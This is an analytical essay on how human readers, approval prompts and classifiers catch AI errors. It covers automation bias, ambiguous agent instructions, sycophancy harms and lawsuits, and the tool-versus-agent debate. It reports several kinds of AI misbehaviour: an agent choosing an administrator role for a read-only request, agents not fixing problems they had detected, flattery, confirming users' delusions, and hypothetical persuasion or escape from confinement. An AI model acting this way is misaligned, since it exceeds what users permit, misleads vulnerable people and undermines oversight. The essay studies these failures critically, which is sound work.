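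While planning the trip, participants who kept many of the model's errors often copied and pasted its text five or six times within a minute, usually in whole paragraphs. Those who kept few errors pasted one to three times and sometimes edited the text afterwards. They also tended to read the task carefully before using the model. One said they started with an idea of what to write, then changed the model's responses to fit it.

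In the ranking task, some people who relied heavily on the model paused for a long time before asking it anything further. They had doubts, but they raised them with the same model, which the researchers had told to defend its errors with convincing explanations. With no independent check, they then accepted its answer.

Liu and colleagues measured errors in the finished work, which only indirectly shows how many errors readers caught. A traveller who leaves a museum out of her plan also leaves out its false admission price, even if she never noticed that the price was false. In the formula's terms, the measure combines the choice to act, *a*, with the catch rate, *d*. Careful behaviour went with fewer errors, but the study can't show that making people read the task first would reduce errors, because people who know more about a subject may both work more carefully and recognise more errors.

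### What makes a catch more likely

Expertise helps readers catch errors, although how much it helps varies. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine radiologists reading brain scans with and without AI. The AI falsely marked some scans as showing an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel. Inexperienced radiologists rated 63.3% of these scans as unremarkable without AI but only 23.3% with it. Very experienced radiologists rated 63.3% as unremarkable in both conditions. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, and the very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment were much less able to resist the AI's errors.

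Expertise may also fade if people use it less. Sánchez reviews a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, who look for precancerous growths called adenomas in the bowel. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations before their centres introduced AI assistance, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI in the three months afterwards. The study was not randomised, so differences in the patients or the season could explain the drop. If the drop reflects a real loss of skill, a catch rate measured when a tool is new will overstate how many errors people catch later.

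Readers catch errors more easily when checking takes little effort. Blanchard and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong answers when those answers cited sources or contained visible inconsistencies, because these gave them something to check. Explanations alone could increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. Liu's participants discovered, when they questioned the model, that an explanation can make an answer feel complete without making it easier to test.

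Sánchez suggests that the effort of checking might also explain why AI has helped more in breast screening than in open-ended diagnosis. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading. A radiologist can check a mark on a mammogram by looking at that part of the image, but a physician checking a complete diagnosis has to redo much of the reasoning. Sánchez presents this explanation as an untested hypothesis.

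General warnings about errors have little effect. Blanchard and colleagues cite a study in which the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students responded to diagnostic advice. In another study, a warning about sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of particular false statements. In signal detection terms, such a warning may slightly lower the threshold for suspecting an error, but it doesn't help people tell good answers from bad ones. Telling people where a system tends to fail seems to work better. One study found that such descriptions helped people verify errors and rely on AI more appropriately in three kinds of task.

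An individual reader cannot detect some faults. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model to warn of a life-threatening reaction to infection. In an independent evaluation that Sánchez cites, it missed about two thirds of cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians saw one patient at a time, so they could not easily work out how often it failed. A person using a chatbot has the same problem if each bad answer looks like an isolated slip.

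### From experiments to ordinary use

These experiments could underestimate how well people protect themselves in ordinary use, because a wrong answer to a puzzle has almost no consequences for the participant. Shaw cautioned in PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* that structured reasoning tasks do not give a complete picture of how people use AI. If $0.20 and instant feedback can double the rejection rate, someone whose salary or patient is at risk might do even better. Researchers also choose errors that are hard to spot, whereas some real errors are obviously absurd.

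Errors were frequent in these studies, which probably made readers more likely to catch them than they would be in ordinary use. The assistant in the puzzles was wrong about half the time, and so was the advice to physicians in the flawed group. The radiologists received wrong suggestions in 12 of 40 cases. People who see that many errors can notice the problem and start to object more readily. Someone whose chatbot has been right for weeks has much less reason to check the next reply, and signal detection theory predicts that she will miss a larger share of its errors.

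People may catch dangerous instructions at a different rate from wrong answers. The administrator needs no arithmetic to see that she should not delete the payment records, as long as she realises the command will delete them. But commands and code can hide their effects, and in one measurement of permission prompts, users caught just 13.6% of dangerous commands. The experiments with puzzles, diagnoses and trips don't show how often someone would stop a chatbot's advice from doing serious harm.

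Invented court citations provide some evidence from real work. Blanchard and colleagues report that courts in several jurisdictions have sanctioned lawyers for filings that contained citations or other legal authorities fabricated by AI. The courts treated these as failures by the lawyers to check their work and did not accept the tool's error as an excuse. A lawyer is trained to recognise a doubtful citation, can look up the case, and risks a penalty for citing one that does not exist. Errors still got through, although few ordinary jobs offer better conditions for catching them.

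The number of court sanctions isn't enough to work out how often lawyers miss invented citations. Suppose courts had sanctioned 500 filings that contained them. If lawyers had removed invented citations from another 49,500 drafts, their catch rate would be 99%. If they had done so in only 500 other drafts, it would be 50%. Filings whose invented citations nobody ever noticed would lower both figures. A lawyer who looks up a case, finds nothing and deletes the citation has no reason to tell anyone. Liu and colleagues could see such edits because their participants had installed software that recorded every paste and deletion, but most people who use a chatbot leave no such record.

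## How readers repair ambiguous instructions

In the experiments on catching errors, the mistakes came from the model. A model can also produce a harmful output by doing exactly what the user typed, when the instruction left something out. Someone who asks a colleague to clear out the office fridge doesn't add that the insulin on the top shelf should stay, because she assumes he knows that or will ask before throwing away medicine.

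People write to language models in the same way. In a chat, they can supply the missing limits once the reply shows how the model interpreted the request. They discard the reply, edit it, or ask again with more detail.

### Grounding and repair

In *Grounding in Communication* (1991), the psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan used the term *grounding* for how people establish that they have understood each other well enough for the purpose at hand. A listener repeats back a phone number but just nods along to a holiday story. People also try to keep their joint effort low, so a speaker often gives a short, rough version and relies on the listener to ask if it isn't enough. An incomplete instruction is therefore efficient, provided the listener can ask about it.

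*Repair* means fixing a failure of understanding. In *Repair After Next Turn* (1992), the sociologist Emanuel Schegloff analysed a form of repair that takes three turns. One person says something, the other responds and reveals a misunderstanding, and the first person corrects it by saying, for example, "No, I meant the other one." Speakers often can't tell that their words were ambiguous until they hear the response.

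In a chat, a user gives an instruction, the model replies, and the user can correct a misunderstanding. The model's reply changes nothing outside the conversation. When the model acts directly, its response to the instruction is the action itself. The user can still say "No, I meant the other one", but by then the action has taken effect.

### Deleting the old test accounts

Suppose the manager of a small booking website tells a model to "delete the old test accounts". She means the 40 accounts with made-up names that her engineers created while building the site. The model writes a database query that deletes every account more than a year old whose email address contains "test". The query matches 52 accounts. Twelve belong to current customers, including an estate agency called Great Estates, whose email address contains those four letters in a row.

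In a chat, the manager might think of Great Estates as soon as she reads the query. If she doesn't read database code well, she might first ask for a version that lists the accounts and recognise customers' names in the list. She can then drop the idea, restrict the query to addresses at her own company, or reply that she meant only the accounts her engineers made.

She might also miss the problem, because she has the 40 accounts in mind and may read "test" in the query as meaning those. She already left out the limit once, and she can overlook it again when she checks the query.

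When an agent asks before acting, whether it prevents a mistake depends largely on the question. "Shall I delete all test accounts more than a year old?" repeats the user's own words, and she will probably say yes. "Twelve of these 52 accounts paid an invoice this year. Should I delete those too?" would stop the mistake, but an agent can only ask this if it has looked at the payment records.

An agent that guesses runs the query and reports that it has deleted 52 old test accounts. The report looks like good news, and the manager learns of the mistake when Great Estates phones. If she has a backup, she can restore the accounts, though the customers may have lost bookings in the meantime. A more careful agent might check for recent payments itself and leave the 12 accounts alone, or deactivate all 52 so that she could undo it.

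### A request for read-only access

In August 2026 Anthropic described a case from inside the company in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information. Cloud platforms control access through roles, which are bundles of permissions, and Claude chose a role that grants full administrative control over the account. The auto mode classifier detected the mismatch between the request and the role and blocked the action.

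This request was clearer than the one about test accounts because it included the limit "read-only". It left open only which role to use. The administrator role would presumably have worked, since someone with full control can also view bills. She would have found the figures on the billing page and had no reason to suspect that she could now delete the company's servers.

An experienced administrator who saw the command in a chat might have recognised the role's name and chosen a narrower role. In this case, an automatic check made the comparison a reader would have made and caught the problem without human involvement. Anthropic chose the case to promote auto mode, so it shows that such a check can work but not how often it does.

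### What first instructions leave out

*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) examined 100 sessions in which people worked with coding agents. In 56% of them, the first instruction left out requirements that later proved necessary. The project itself contained enough information for an agent to infer 52% of the useful requirements that users added later. The rest had to come from the users.

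The researchers then built TiGanEval, a set of 64 software and research tasks in which a simulated user does not know everything the task requires. In their running example, an online checkout keeps timing out, and the user asks for a module that retries the payment. According to the logs, a payment that times out has usually gone through, so an agent that follows the instruction literally will charge customers twice. Asking the user wouldn't help, because she doesn't know this either, and a reader can only supply limits that she is aware of.

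Each task has five requirements, and the first instruction covers at most two. Eight leading models completed 61% to 83% of the tasks when they received all five requirements. When they received only the first instruction, they completed 3% to 28% at the first attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 64% to 11%. The tasks are deliberately hard, so these figures don't show how often agents fail on ordinary requests.

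In 21 of 100 failed attempts that the researchers audited, the agent ran a test that showed the problem but made no change to fix it. Agents did better after the simulated user complained about a consequence, such as a double charge, which a real customer would already have suffered. They fixed 37% to 59% of the reported problems in their next version, but met at most 18% of the remaining unstated requirements before anyone complained about them.

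### Instructions that arrive in pieces

A user who corrects a chat reply is giving her instruction in parts, and models can handle this badly. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) tested 15 models in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. They split complete instructions from existing tests into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. On average, the models scored 39% lower than when they received the whole instruction at once.

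When the researchers put all the pieces in one message, the models kept about 95% of their original performance. The loss therefore came from spreading the instruction over several turns rather than from rewording it. The models tended to guess the missing details early, produce a complete answer, and build on that answer even when later messages contradicted it.

In one of the six tasks, the model had to write commands for other software, which is close to making tool calls. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got 97.8% of these right when it received the full instruction at once and 36.3% when it received the instruction in pieces. In a chat, a premature attempt only gives the user a little more to read. If software ran every attempt as it appeared, each wrong guess would take effect before the user had finished explaining.

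These models are now more than a year old, and newer ones may do better. Few real users reveal one detail at a time, but splitting an instruction into just two pieces caused the problem in both models that Laban and Hayashi tested this way. A user can avoid the problem by starting a new conversation with everything in one message. Restating all the details at the end of the old conversation helped less. On four of the tasks, it raised GPT-4o's average from 59% to 77%, compared with 93% for the complete instruction.

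### Agents that ask first

Clarifying questions can recover much of what an instruction leaves out. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 100 tasks from real software jobs that had each paid at least $4,000 on the freelance marketplace Upwork. An agent receives an incomplete request, questions a simulated client with no limit on length, and then builds the software without further help. The researchers ran two models under three conditions and counted the tasks on which the software passed every test.

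| Model | No questions | After questions | Complete requirements from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

For both models, asking questions closed more than half the gap between the incomplete request and the complete requirements. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the nine models in the main comparison, passed 67% of the tasks after asking questions.

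The conditions were favourable because the agents had instructions to ask questions, the client knew every requirement, and another model checked each answer before the agent saw it. The experiment shows that good answers help, but it gives little evidence of how often agents ask without being told to. Even under these conditions, agents sometimes misunderstood the answers. Depending on the model, they later misstated 3% to 6% of the requirements that the client had fully explained.

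Questions also take up the user's time. *ClarEval (2026)*, a test of eleven coding agents, penalises redundant questions on the grounds that one precise question is more useful than ten vague ones. *Asking What Matters (2026)* tries to improve the questions agents ask about incomplete software tasks, which could reduce the burden on users. In the original Upwork conversations where clients revealed requirements after the initial request, an average of 69% of those requirements came up in the first quarter of the conversation. This suggests that agents can ask many of their questions early, so a client might answer one batch and then leave the agent to work.

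### Showing people a plan's assumptions

An agent can show its plan and the assumptions behind it instead of asking questions. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether thinking about a plan's assumptions helps people find its errors. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with a plan and a draft that GPT-4o had prepared in advance. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft.

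One group had to choose a step in the plan and identify the assumption behind it, either from a short list or in their own words. A second group considered what would happen if an important step failed or changed, and a third group did both exercises. The control group only clicked "Proceed".

In the raw results, people who did the assumptions exercise accepted the fewest faulty plans, but the difference was statistically significant only against the what-if group, not the control group. The abstract still presents the exercise as the most effective way to reduce overreliance.

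In a second analysis, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions group did worse than the control group, judging an estimated 33% of cases correctly compared with 52%. The raw results put the assumptions group ahead, so the two analyses conflict, although Ghosh and colleagues describe them as consistent. The adjusted analysis also makes the faulty plans easier to judge than the sound ones, whereas the raw results make them harder, so it may have swapped correct and incorrect judgements by mistake. Until the conflict is resolved, the experiment does not establish that showing people a plan's assumptions helps them find errors.

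Interviews with 12 other people give some idea of how the exercise could help. One participant had skimmed a draft and did not know how to start checking it. The exercise led them back to a particular step that seemed to rely on information the task had not supplied. But GPT-4o wrote the list of assumptions, and a model may leave out an assumption because it fails to detect it. In the booking example, the manager would probably have been alerted by a list that included "every address containing 'test' belongs to a test account", but not by one that said only "old means more than a year".

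### Inferring goals and inferring permission

Defenders of direct execution can reply that newer models infer what people want quite well, and that constant questions would defeat the purpose of delegating. The second point is strong. When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it complained that frequent approval requests kept users from starting a large task and walking away. A few questions about the whole task may be a reasonable compromise, since Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of requests to approve single actions.

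There is also some evidence that models can infer unstated wishes. Liu and colleagues used TiGanEval to compare agents told to treat the instruction as the complete specification with agents told to treat it as evidence of what the user needed. With the second approach, the share of requirements that the leading models met on their first attempt was 16 to 34 percentage points higher. The models still did much worse than they did with full instructions. Making them write a plan first did not help any of the three models tested this way complete more tasks.

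These benchmarks measure whether an agent achieves the user's goal, not whether it stays within what the user would permit along the way. An agent could fully understand that the manager wants a tidy database and still delete customers she would never have let it touch. In the billing case, the agent understood the goal well enough, but it needed to give someone access to the bills and nothing else.

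Mistakes about permission can also be harder to notice. If an agent builds the wrong report, its user will usually notice when she opens it. But the right report will look fine even if the agent has given the whole company access to the salary data behind it. Judging what is permitted also often takes different evidence from working out what the task requires. A project's files can show what its software has to do, but a login that allows an agent to delete customer records doesn't show that the manager wants it to.

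An agent can respect such limits without asking about everything. Suppose *q* is the chance that its reading of an instruction goes beyond what the user would allow, *L* is the loss if it does, and *k* is the cost of interrupting her. If her answer is reliable, the agent should ask when *q* × *L* is greater than *k*. If an interruption costs £2 and deleting the 12 customers would cost £6,000, it should ask whenever the chance of overstepping is above one in 3,000. If the worst outcome is a badly named draft that would cost 50p of her time to fix, it should never ask.

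*q* is hard to estimate. An agent that only searches for "test" may put the chance of a mistake close to zero, because it has seen nothing to suggest that Great Estates exists. Listing the 52 accounts and checking them for recent payments would take almost no effort and would show the agent that it needed to ask.

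## Chat harms in which the reader was the one harmed

Someone who asks a chatbot whether her colleagues are plotting against her can be harmed by reading the reply, which can make her more hopeless or surer of something false. She is the only person in a position to reject the reply, and it affects the judgement she would need to do so. An administrator checking a command does not have this problem, because the files at risk are on a server and reading a bad command does not make her worse at recognising it.

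Readers are less likely to catch every misleading reply in a long conversation. Suppose a person rejects nine out of ten misleading replies. Over 30 such replies, the chance that she accepts at least one is about 96%. She then bases her next question on the reply she accepted, so later misleading replies look more plausible and she rejects fewer of them.

Real conversations show a similar pattern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chat service. To protect users' privacy, language models rated the conversations and summarised groups of similar ones. When replies risked moderately or severely distorting a user's beliefs, the risk usually grew as the conversation went on. Users mostly sought agreement and built on it, and rarely tested their beliefs against reality.

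### Self-harm, delusion, dependence and flattery

Encouragement of self-harm is the gravest of these harms. A chatbot can agree with a person in crisis that nothing will improve, or keep talking when it should direct them to help. OpenAI says in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that it trains its models to point people to crisis helplines, but that in rare cases the models may not behave as intended. It also says long conversations are particularly challenging for the model. The model's safeguards may therefore weaken at the same time as the person's judgement.

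A chatbot can also reinforce a delusion by treating it as fact. Sharma and colleagues describe conversations in which users suspected that relatives, employers or intelligence agencies were watching them. The model answered with words such as "CONFIRMED" and treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof. In other conversations it endorsed users' claims to be prophets or gods. The most common mechanism was agreement with what the user already believed, and the model seldom invented anything itself.

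When emotional dependence leads a user to stop talking to other people, nobody else can tell her that a reply sounds wrong. Some users in the study consulted Claude before almost every action, asking, for example, whether to shower or eat first. About a quarter of the conversations that showed moderate or severe reliance involved people with no working support from family, friends or professionals.

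Flattery can distort the decisions of people who are otherwise well. For example, someone describes a quarrel with her partner, and the model, given only her side, calls him a narcissist and drafts a breakup message. Sharma and colleagues found users who sent messages like this and immediately regretted it. One summary includes the phrase "it wasn't me", although these users had read the messages and sent them themselves.

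### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o markedly more sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

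The fault came partly from training on users' approval. In reinforcement learning, a model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Suppose a user says she wants to cut off her sister, and 80% of raters give a thumbs-up to a reply praising her courage, while 60% give one to a reply asking what the sister would say. Training on these ratings favours the first reply, regardless of how the estrangement turns out.

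OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes, including some to memory, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. It calls this an early assessment and did not isolate how much the ratings contributed.

Users' approval also helped the update get through testing. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release, and its other tests looked good. A small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company released the update because of the users' positive response. It later called this the wrong decision.

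The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts users' complaints that the model had become fawning. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Users' ratings had helped cause the fault, but their complaints exposed it within days. Someone pleased by a single reply has little reason to mark it down, while people who compare several replies can notice that the model praises everything.

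Anthropic's data show which harms such ratings are likely to miss. Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 user-rated interactions. Those with a moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs, values or actions received a thumbs-up more often than average, as did conversations in which users had visibly adopted a false belief. Ratings fell well below average only where users had acted or judged against their own values, often with signs of regret. A developer who relies on ratings may therefore learn that a user regrets a message to his ex-wife, but miss that another now falsely believes his neighbours are spying on him, because he gave the conversation a thumbs-up.

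### The lawsuits

Several families have sued over such harms. Their claims about a chatbot's role in a death are allegations unless a court has made a finding on them.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is one of the early cases. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for talking to chatbots with invented personalities, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025, a federal court in Florida let her claims of defective design and failure to warn proceed. The parties later settled before the court reached the merits, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, so the case never established whether the chatbot contributed to his death.

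*Raine v. OpenAI* concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from Orange County, California, who died by suicide. The plaintiffs allege, among other things, that ChatGPT failed to disengage from its conversations with him. At the end of January 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered the case to be coordinated with others against OpenAI so that they could share evidence-gathering and common legal questions. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13 cases, while The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) counts 12. Five of the eight cases in the plaintiffs' motion for coordination were wrongful-death claims over people aged 16 to 48.

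The coordinated proceeding was still open in October 2026. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that Tech Justice Law, an advocacy organisation, had just filed four more suits with other lawyers and expected the suits to join the proceeding.

One of the coordinated cases concerns a person who was not the user. Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her estate alleges that ChatGPT convinced him he was a warrior with a divine purpose. His own estate alleges in a separate federal suit that it told him his mother was trying to kill him. In April 2026 a federal judge let that suit continue alongside the state case, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The judge did not decide whether the allegations were true.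 If they are, Adams depended on her son to reject replies that she may never have seen.

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states filed separate suits on 14 October. They allege that the company made unfounded claims about ChatGPT's safety and, according to Bernard and Hendrix, that its models build dependency through sycophancy and imitation of emotion. No court has established these allegations, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). OpenAI pointed to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users, and said that "no system can be perfect", in a statement quoted in Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

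### From percentages to people

The lawsuits cannot show how common these harms are. OpenAI published estimates for ChatGPT in October 2025, and Sharma and colleagues measured rates on Claude.ai two months later. The two sets of figures have different denominators, so they are not directly comparable.

| What the company looked for | Share | Out of | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | Users active in a week | OpenAI |
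| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | Users active in a week | OpenAI |
| Possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | Users active in a week | OpenAI |
| Severe vulnerability in the user | About 0.3% | Conversations | Sharma and colleagues |
| Severe potential to distort the user's beliefs | 0.076% | Conversations | Sharma and colleagues |
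| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% | Conversations | Sharma and colleagues |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% | Conversations | Sharma and colleagues |

A small share of a very large number can still be many people. Sharma and colleagues put ChatGPT's audience at more than 800 million users a week. OpenAI's 0.15% is 15 people in every 10,000, so for suicidal planning or intent the calculation is

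800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,200,000 people a week.

The same calculation gives 560,000 people a week with possible signs of psychosis or mania. The groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice.

These estimates depend on how accurate the detection is. If it wrongly flagged one user in 2,000, those errors alone would come to 0.05% of users, most of the 0.07% estimated for psychosis and mania. The detection also misses some people. OpenAI acknowledges both problems and warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

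The Claude.ai percentages are shares of conversations, and one person can have many conversations, so they can't be converted into numbers of people. In the sample, 0.076% is about 1,140 conversations. The researchers consider their counts of adopted beliefs and regretted actions a likely lower bound, since someone who regrets following a reply may never return to say so. Errors can also make the figures too high. The model's severity ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient test on a scale with only four levels.

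The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, although it stayed below 10%. The timing roughly matches the release of two new Claude models. But users may also have become more willing to disclose personal problems, or different people may have started giving ratings, and the researchers could not separate these explanations.

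### People who were already at risk

OpenAI's figures cover ChatGPT users in distress, many of whom would have been in distress without it. The company points out that mental health symptoms exist in every society, so any product with hundreds of millions of users will have some users in crisis. People who are lonely or becoming ill may also turn to a chatbot because of their condition. In that case, heavy use would correlate with worsening health even if the chatbot had no effect.

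This is a serious objection, and neither company's data resolve it. To measure the effect, researchers would have to compare similar people with and without the chatbot, or with two versions of it. The GPT-4o update came close to such an experiment, because the model changed within days while its users stayed largely the same. But the rollback began only about three days after the full release, which is very little time to detect a change in rare events such as suicide attempts.

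Causation is disputed in individual cases too. Soelberg had been through a divorce and had struggled with alcohol, according to his estate's own complaint. In another suit, described in Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*, a man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT deepened delusions he already had. By contrast, the parents of Mathias Habib, who was 15 when he died in April 2026, say in LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) that he had no history of mental health problems and that the police found none. They say his conversations with ChatGPT changed over his last three months, after he began asking about Stoic philosophy. If a court accepts their account, prior illness will not explain his death, though one case cannot show how often that is true.

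An existing illness also doesn't rule out that the chatbot contributed to the harm. A person with a delusion may have kept it to himself until a reply persuaded him to act on it. There is evidence that changing the model can improve the replies such people read. OpenAI estimates that its October 2025 changes cut the share of replies about self-harm that fell short of its own standards by 65%. Clinicians who compared replies to difficult examples found 52% fewer undesirable ones from the new GPT-5 model than from GPT-4o, although they agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time across the mental health topics they judged. These figures describe the model's replies and don't show how many people came to less harm.

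Averages can also hide how poorly protected this group is. Suppose that severely vulnerable users account for one conversation in 300 and reject 10% of harmful replies, while everyone else rejects 90%. If harmful replies were spread evenly across conversations, readers would reject 89.7% of them overall and would look like a good safeguard. But harmful replies may be concentrated among the people least able to reject them. Sharma and colleagues found that the potential for distortion rose with the severity of a user's vulnerability.

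### Why a permission prompt would not have helped

In all of these cases, a person read the model's output before anything happened outside the conversation. If the chatbots contributed to the harm as alleged, having a reader did not make chat safe for the people concerned. Restoring human review to other tasks would not have protected them either, because a reply that feeds a delusion requires no action from software and so would not have triggered a permission prompt.

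Suppose a million conversations include 100 harmful commands and 500 replies that would reinforce a delusion. Readers stop 90 of the commands and none of the replies, so chat causes 510 harms. If the commands run without a reader checking them, the total rises to 600. Harms from commands increase tenfold, from 10 to 100, while the number of reinforced delusions stays at 500. Someone who looked only at the totals would conclude that the reader made little difference, while looking only at commands would make chat seem very safe.

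The two types of harm also tend to arise in different kinds of use. Software development made up about 40% of conversations on Claude.ai, and fewer than 1% of those had a moderate or severe potential for distortion, compared with about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. Letting a coding agent run its own commands therefore changes little for the people most exposed to these harms, because they will still read the replies themselves.

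Agents that can send email are a partial exception, because they could send a message the user might regret before she has time to reconsider it.

When reading a model's replies is what harms someone, protection has to come from the model's own behaviour or from someone or something outside the conversation. Habib's parents allege that ChatGPT never alerted them during the 23 days from when he asked directly about ending his life until he died. OpenAI now moves sensitive conversations that begin with other models to safer ones, so chat has an automatic check while the reader is still there.

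## Whether a text-only system must persuade someone to cause harm

A decade before ChatGPT, people were debating whether a very capable AI would be safe if it could only give advice. Those who thought so argued that text has no effect until a person acts on it, and the person can decline. On that view, a text-only system could cause harm only by persuading someone to cause it.

### Tools and oracles

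In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of the Singularity Institute, which worked on the dangers of advanced AI. One of his complaints, reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was that the institute neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The driver can follow that route, change the settings or ignore it.

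Karnofsky described tools and agents as two-step procedures with the same first step, which is to calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the available data. In the second step, a tool displays that action, with its likely consequences and some alternatives, while an agent carries it out. *Tools versus agents*, a reply to Karnofsky, imagines a system that is asked to "prevent human suffering" and comes up with two plans, killing everyone and curing all diseases. A person who sees both plans will choose to cure all diseases.

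Programmers can usually separate working out a plan from carrying it out, so Karnofsky expected that they could build even a highly capable system as a tool, which he thought would be "far more safe". He also saw no reason for a tool to deceive its user, because its program doesn't reward it when the user accepts its plan.

The philosophers Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom were more cautious in *Thinking inside the box* (2012), which examined the Oracle AI, a system that acts on the world only by answering questions. They concluded that even this narrow approach presents considerable challenges. People have to confine an oracle because it may have goals of its own, unlike Karnofsky's tool, which has no goals and needs no confinement.

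### Replies to the case for tools

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, had long argued that confinement fails if the system can talk to its keeper, because a sufficiently capable system might persuade even a keeper who was determined at the start to let it out. This became known as the AI-box argument. Under this argument, the system still has to persuade someone.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) raised a problem that doesn't depend on persuasion. Suppose an AI proposes a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer. If nobody can check how the protein will fold, the user has to trust the answer or give up the cure. Programmers could require answers that people can understand, but then they have to define what counts as a good explanation. For example, if they score the system on how much the user likes the result,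 a false explanation that leads her to that result will score well.

Yudkowsky also wrote that he had made little progress in saying precisely what people gain when a human approves an AI's suggestion.

The writer Gwern made a different objection in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, arguing that tools may be safer but people won't stick with them, partly because agents are faster. If a human overseer accounts for half the time a trading program takes to reach each decision, the program can never run more than twice as fast while she remains, so removing her becomes more attractive as the program improves. Gwern also expected agents to become more intelligent than tools, because a system that can choose which data to gather or which experiment to run learns more efficiently than one limited to the data it is given.

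A tool might even recommend the move from chat to direct action. *Tools want to become agents* points out that the best plan for reaching a goal uses the available resources well, and the AI is one of those resources. A manager who asks a chatbot how to answer 5,000 customer emails may get instructions for connecting a model to the inbox. After she reads and approves that one plan, nobody reads the emails.

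The economic part of Gwern's argument has held up well. OpenAI connected ChatGPT to outside services less than four months after launching it. Like Gwern, *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that companies make their models more agentic because users want it and it makes business sense. But this doesn't show that chat was unsafe while people were still reading the replies.

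Karnofsky's claim that a tool has no reason to deceive depends on how developers train the tool. Training for the April 2025 GPT-4o update rewarded replies that users liked, and the model became more flattering. The model had no software tools to misuse in those conversations, but its training still favoured replies for their effect on the reader.

### Predictions that bring themselves about

An accurate forecast can also cause harm. Suppose a widely trusted system predicts what share of a bank's customers will withdraw their savings this week. If it predicts 2%, customers stay calm, and the true share is 1% or 3%. If it predicts 100%, everyone rushes to the bank and the true share is 100%.

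Suppose its developers train it to minimise (*x* − *y*)², where *x* is the predicted percentage and *y* is the actual one. The calm forecast is always off by one point, so its error is 1. The forecast of a bank run has an error of zero. Training therefore favours the forecast that ruins the bank, although nobody gave the system that aim.

*Underspecification of Oracle AI* describes self-fulfilling prophecies, forecasts that bring themselves about, and gives the stock market as an example. It adds that an oracle judged on accuracy has an incentive to make the world more predictable, even when its forecast isn't exactly self-fulfilling. According to *Predicting perverse donors*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a system that can only predict may still lead people to do things they would otherwise never have considered.

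A self-fulfilling forecast works only if people believe it, but it does not have to deceive them. A customer who checks a forecast of a bank run by walking past the bank will see the queue and correctly conclude that she should withdraw her money.

In *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong (2017) proposed the counterfactual oracle, which chooses its answer as if nobody will read it. Software hides a random selection of forecasts from everyone, later scores them against what happened, and trains the system only on those scores. People read the other forecasts. In the bank example, hidden forecasts cannot start a panic, so the system learns to predict about 2%. The design can fail if several organisations run such oracles, because hiding one oracle's forecast doesn't stop customers from reading another's.

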